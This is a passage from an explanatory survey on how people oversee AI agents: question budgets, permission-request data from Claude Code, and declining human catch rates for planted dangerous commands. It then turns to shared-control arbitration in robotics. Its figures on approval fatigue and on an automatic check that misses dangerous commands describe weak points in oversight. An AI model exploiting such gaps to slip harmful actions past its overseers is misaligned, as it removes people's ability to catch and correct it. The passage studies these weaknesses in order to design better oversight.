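In the paper's headline result, budgets keep 86 to 94 percent of the reward. Agents can earn much of that reward without asking questions, so the last column is a better measure of what a budget gives up. The questions that a three-question limit prevents earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average of 3.5. A limit of three therefore makes sense for users who would give up two points to save one unit of attention.

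Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the person's attention by only 16 percent. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method did not reduce it at all and slightly lowered the reward. Dong and colleagues found that their method did better than fixed limits in most conditions, so its performance may depend on how well a model estimates the value of its own questions.

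The best limit also depends on the model. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When a unit of attention was valued at three points, the three models that used questions best did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. A low limit can also hide the worse problem of agents failing to learn what users want even when they can ask freely. On a shopping task with about seven unstated requirements per purchase, agents with no limit learned only 31 percent of them.

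The researchers also had each model review its questions before asking them, using a record of what the user had already told it. With the same limits, this cut the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent, mainly by removing questions that weren't worth asking. Without the record, the review did harm because it removed good and bad questions alike.

A question budget for each conversation doesn't coordinate agents that share a person. Ten agents allowed three questions each can still send her thirty. The budget also counts a question about a $5 mistake the same as one about a $4,000 mistake, unless the designers exempt the serious ones. A common budget for all her agents would need a rule for which of them may use it, and pair prices address that problem.

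### How people supervise agents in practice

The models above depend on how often people respond, and the companies that sell agents have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The more experienced group also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

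Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. Another reason may be that a turn without approval stops contains more steps that a person could interrupt. Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. In 32 percent of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

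Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 percent it clarified a vague request, and in 11 percent it sought approval. Claude sorted the sessions into these categories, and the figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments. Among other companies' agents built on Claude, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex.

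OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1 percent of its staff by daily use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, or more than seven and a half hours for each hour of an eight-hour workday. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel worn out from supervising several agents at once. Some organizations already adjust for scarce attention. Wang and colleagues mention that when few staff are on duty, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the threshold at which its customer-service agents hand over to them.

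### Does attention fall as requests mount?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

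To measure attention, researchers need to know how many dangerous requests people catch. An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may have been safe, and people often reject a plan because they want to improve it, so rejections don't prove vigilance.

Anthropic had an outside company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

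Several things limit this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but points out that the automatic check missed 11 percent of the same commands.

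Even if real users are several times as attentive, approval requests are worth far less than the earlier examples assumed. For the checkout change, if the reviewer never blocks a good change, a check is worth 0.54 instead of 4 when the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of bad changes, and 0.2 when the reviewer catches 5 percent, both less than its cost of 2.

If the requests themselves cause the decline, each one makes later ones less useful. Suppose the catch rate falls steadily from 17 to 5 percent over 50 requests, or 0.24 points per request. A request at the start of a session then has a 17 percent chance of stopping its command if that command is dangerous, but it lowers the catch rate for each of the next 50 requests by 0.24 points, a total of 12 points. If every command is equally risky, this loss cancels about 70 percent of the early request's benefit. If the early command was harmless,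 asking about it only reduced the chance of catching later dangerous ones. Pair prices omit this effect because Wang and colleagues assume that the hundredth answer is as good as the first.

In other models, the system has to infer the human's condition. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, models a system that chooses at each step whether a person or a machine controls a robot. The person's performance depends on fatigue or skill that the system can't observe. *Multi-robot allocation of assistance from a shared uncertain operator*, by Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), considers several robots that share such a person. According to Wang and colleagues, the robots bid for the person's help, and the method weighs the direct benefit of that help against what it would reveal about the person's performance.

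Finding out how attentive the person is also uses some of her attention. Planted dangerous commands, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, would measure her catch rate directly, but it would take several dozen to distinguish a rate of 17 percent from one of 5 percent.

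## Blending human and machine control instead of switching

In the models so far, either the person or the agent has control at any moment. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, the person and the robot can both control the arm at once. A joystick usually controls fewer directions of movement than the arm can make, and its signal is noisy, so picking up a bottle with the joystick alone is slow. In shared autonomy, the robot infers from the person's movements which object they want and continuously combines its own commands with theirs. The rule for combining them is called arbitration.

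Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace this kind of system to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers wanted computers to adjust an operator's commands during work on space stations. The older literature uses the term "traded control" for systems in which human and machine take turns instead. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blended inputs and 12 that traded control. Papers that tested more than two people had a median of 10 participants, so most of what researchers know about users' preferences comes from small groups.

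### Inferring the goal from the path

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, infer the person's goal by asking how much of a detour the path so far would be on the way to each object. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, the probability of goal *G* is proportional to

P(*G*) × exp(−[C(start to here) + C(here to *G*) − C(start to *G*)]).

The expression in square brackets is the detour. Suppose a cup stands 30 cm straight ahead of the robot's hand, and a bottle stands 40 cm to the right of the cup, 50 cm from the hand. The person has moved the hand 15 cm directly toward the bottle. The cup is still closer, at 24 cm to the bottle's 35, so a robot that assumed people want the nearest object would guess the cup. But going to the cup from here would make the whole path 39 cm instead of 30, while the path to the bottle has no detour. If every 5 cm of detour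 counts as one unit of cost and both objects were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person wants the bottle is now 86 percent.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, this method identified the right object for much more of each movement than guessing the nearest one did. But when one object stood behind another, a small deviation from the straight line made the method favor the farther object, even if the person wanted the nearer one.

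### Weighting the two commands

Once the robot has a goal, it computes its own command P and combines it with the user's command U:

command = (1 − α) × U + α × P.

In policy blending, a weight α sets the robot's share of control, from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. The weight should grow with the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. Designers measure that confidence in different ways. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment used the distance to the goal, with confidence rising as the hand got closer. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the robot's belief about the goal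 in bits, and infers the goal from the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the person in the example now pushes the joystick straight to the right at 10 cm per second, which is 37 degrees off the direction of the bottle. The robot's command is 10 cm per second directly toward the bottle. The table uses each measure as the weight:

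| Measure of confidence | Weight α | Remaining error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the bottle, with zero confidence at 50 cm | 0.30 | 26° |
| 1 minus the entropy of the belief | 0.42 | 21° |
| Gap between the two probabilities | 0.73 | 10° |
| Probability of the bottle | 0.86 | 5° |

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how strongly a robot should help by having eight students steer its arm to one of two objects by moving their own arms in front of a camera. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but stopped short of full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also varied whether the task was easy or hard and whether the robot's first guess was right.

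Tasks took 30 seconds longer when the robot's guess was wrong, and the aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall. But on hard tasks with a right guess, every participant was faster in the aggressive mode. The experiment made the robot guess wrong half the time, and Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. A wrong takeover therefore lost about five times as much time as a right one gained, and by the thresholds described earlier, the robot should take over only when it is at least 84 percent sure. That figure averages over easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the aggressive mode was no faster even when the robot was right, so speed alone would not justify it there at any level of confidence. However, with eight participants, the three-way interaction between difficulty, correctness and mode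 was not statistically significant.

Participants mostly preferred whichever mode was faster, although some chose the timid one on easy tasks because they felt more in control. Task difficulty may also explain why one earlier study found that users liked full autonomy on a complex planning task, while another found that they preferred to grasp objects manually. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, that arbitration should depend on the individual user and on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

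### Two safe commands that cause a collision

A weighted sum of two commands can be worse than either one alone. Suppose a wheelchair 60 cm wide is moving at 1 meter per second toward a pillar 40 cm wide and 2 meters ahead. To pass, the chair's center must be at least 50 cm to one side of the pillar's center. The person steers left at 0.4 meters per second, and the wheelchair's computer steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would move the chair 80 cm sideways in two seconds and clear the pillar. With equal weights, the commands cancel out and the chair hits the pillar head-on. With a weight of α = 0.7 on the computer's command, the chair moves 32 cm to the right and still hits it. The chair avoids a collision only if α is below about 0.19 or above about 0.81, so switching is safer than blending here.

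Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, explains that the failure occurs because the machine picks its single best plan without considering the person's choice, and the arbitration rule then averages the two. He shows that this weighted sum follows from a probabilistic model of the person and machine if the machine's possible plans form one bell curve. The wider the curve, the larger the person's weight. But the good plans for avoiding a pillar form two clusters, one on each side. A machine that keeps both clusters can use the person's leftward steering to choose a left-hand plan and help them pass on that side.

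Trautman also proves that linear blending is generally suboptimal on a joint measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. His own method maximizes that measure, so the proof doesn't show how much a user would notice the loss from blending.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Blending toward the most likely goal offers little help while the robot is unsure of the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treats the problem as a POMDP. The hidden state is the person's goal, and each joystick movement is an observation that updates the robot's belief. The robot minimizes the expected cost of reaching the goal, plus a penalty for departing from the person's command.

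Solving this POMDP exactly is intractable, so they use hindsight optimization, another name for the QMDP approximation described earlier, which here assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step. For each goal *g*, the robot calculates Q_g(*x*, *a*, *u*), the total cost of taking action *a* in position *x*, given the person's input *u*, and then doing the best thing for that goal. It weights these costs by its belief *b*,

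Q(*b*, *a*, *u*) = Σ *b*(*g*) × Q_g(*x*, *a*, *u*),

and moves in the direction that lowers the result.

Suppose the cup and the bottle are 50 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot gives each a 50 percent chance of being the goal. A blending system that sets the robot's weight by the gap between the probabilities would give it zero weight, so the robot would not help. But the hand is 51 cm from both objects, and moving it 10 cm straight ahead brings it within 41.2 cm of either. Moving it 10 cm toward the cup leaves 41.0 cm to go if the person wants the cup and 41.9 cm if they want the bottle, an average of 41.5 cm. Going straight ahead is therefore best, and the robot can do it before it knows the goal.

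Once the hand is directly between the objects, 10 cm from each, moving 5 cm toward the cup leaves either 5 or 15 cm to go. If both objects are equally likely targets, the average is still 10 cm, so the robot gains nothing and should leave the steering to the person. If the person's movements raise the cup's probability to 80 percent, the average distance left after the same move is 7 cm, and the robot should help.

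Hindsight optimization averages the costs of actions over the possible goals, whereas the impedance-guidance method of 2026 averages the robot's commands for each goal before blending in the person's command. If a vase stood between the cup and the bottle, averaging a leftward and a rightward command could send the robot into it, but a cost function that included the vase would assign that motion a high cost whichever goal was right. The cost function in Javdani and colleagues' experiment left out obstacles, so the experiment didn't test this advantage.

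### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues compared their method, hindsight optimization, with policy blending in a study of 10 people who had experience with robots. With each method, participants used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Hindsight optimization was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less input from the participants (p = 0.021).

Participants rated which system they preferred on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, and the average was 2.9. They also rated blending higher when asked whether they would like to use it, 4.9 compared with 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Javdani and colleagues had expected hindsight optimization, the faster system, to be more popular. Participants recognized that it was faster but felt less in control, and one disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

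Some users who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and made only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, perhaps because they wanted to approach the object differently. This contradicts the model's assumption that people steer as they would without help.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about several goals. The blending system measured confidence by distance, so it didn't help at the start of a movement, when hindsight optimization already helped. Blending with a belief-based weight might have narrowed the gap in speed.

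### Blending with learned robot policies

Many newer systems get the robot's command from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model may rate several very different movements as equally good, and one drawn at random can conflict with the person's command, as in the pillar example.

*Assistron* (2026) treats the person's command as evidence about which movement they want, and uses it to guide the network as it generates the movement. In a test on one task, putting a grape in a drawer, this gave more consistent help than a weighted sum of the person's and the network's commands, which could become ineffective when the two conflicted.

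*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses and updates them as new evidence comes in. In its study, 12 people compared this method with direct control and two other assistance systems, CASPER and *SAPS* (2026), which blends the person's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model. Eleven preferred the new method and one preferred direct control. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs", while CASPER kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal. Participants found the new method about as intuitive as direct control.

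This is a much clearer preference than in the 2015 study, and it suggests that people will accept strong assistance if it rarely works against them. But the method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and it does not show which feature users liked.

### When to blend and when to hand over

*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes switching as blending with a step function, in which the weight jumps between 0 and 1. In practice, blending suits tasks made up of many small movements that the person can correct immediately, such as guiding an arm or a wheelchair, but the person must be present throughout. Steering a blended arm for an hour takes an hour of one person's time, whereas ten robots that each switch to human control for three minutes an hour take half an hour in total.

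Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy*, point out that a robot with full control of a task ignores the person's commands, so the person can't change the destination on the way. They propose combining the goals of human and robot instead of their motion commands. *BlenDAgger* (2026) combines switching with blending. The robot works alone until the person chooses to intervene, then blends the person's action with its own and uses the result as training data.

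Many decisions that software agents make have no useful intermediate option. An agent can't half-send a message, and if a manager would pay a $100 invoice and the agent would dispute it, paying $50 is not a compromise that either intended. The agent can still use the idea behind hindsight optimization, because the formula compares whole actions instead of averaging them. Whether the manager wants to pay the invoice or dispute it, someone has to check the amount against the order and find the earlier correspondence. The agent can do this work immediately, just as the arm can move forward before it is clear which object the person wants.

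The final step still requires a choice, and hindsight optimization is poorly suited to making it because, as a form of QMDP, it assigns no value to asking questions. This does little harm when the user is steering with a joystick, since every movement provides evidence of their goal. An absent manager provides none, so the agent must calculate the value of asking and then wait, act or stop, as in the earlier models.

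### Attention and responsibility

A person who is already steering doesn't need the several seconds that a distracted driver needs to take over a car. This advantage shrinks as the robot's input is given more weight. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, participants steered less precisely when the robot assisted aggressively, which made their goals harder to infer. Some followed the robot's motion without realizing they were no longer in control. Better assistance can thus make people passive observers even while their hands are on the controls.

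Blending also makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a command. After a handover, a log can show who had control when a mistake happened. In the pillar example, neither the person's command nor the machine's would have caused a collision on its own, so the fault lies in the arbitration rule and with whoever designed it. An investigator could establish this only if the system had recorded both commands and the weight.

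That reconstruction is harder with the design that *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) calls policy shaping. The person's command goes into the robot's policy, and only the policy's output moves the machine, so the log has no separate human contribution to measure.

### When the inferred goal is wrong

An agent that takes over a decision and misjudges the goal may continue until someone notices, as when one of the Fridays cancelled the weekly research meeting. In a blended system, an attentive person feels the error almost immediately because the robot arm pulls the wrong way. Dragan and Srinivasa saw participants respond by moving against the robot, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them.

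Whether the person can override the robot depends on α, the robot's weight in the blend. Suppose the robot is heading for the bottle at 10 cm per second and the person pushes in the opposite direction at the same speed. With α = 0.73, the hand still moves toward the bottle at 4.6 cm per second until the robot revises its belief. With α = 0.30, it moves in the person's direction at 4 cm per second. Capping α below 0.5 therefore lets the person prevail at equal speeds, but it also limits how much the robot can help when it is right. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always find a command that moves the hand, except in extreme cases, such as when the robot opposes every command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it.

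The robot can also reinforce its own mistake. Suppose it measures confidence by the hand's distance from the bottle. If the arm drifts 10 cm closer while the person hesitates, the robot's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If the person then pushed back at full speed, they would only stop the hand. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by inferring the goal only from the person's inputs, not from the movements the robot adds.

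People could correct a wrong guess sooner if they saw it before the arm moved. Users normally can't see the robot's belief, so *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes two ways to display it on the camera image. The simpler display draws a box around the most likely object. The other draws a box around every candidate, with a label and a confidence score, and colors each box on a scale from red for low confidence to green for high. With the second display, someone reaching for the cup could see that the robot gave the bottle a confidence of 86 percent, and move the joystick more clearly toward the cup before the robot's share of control grew.
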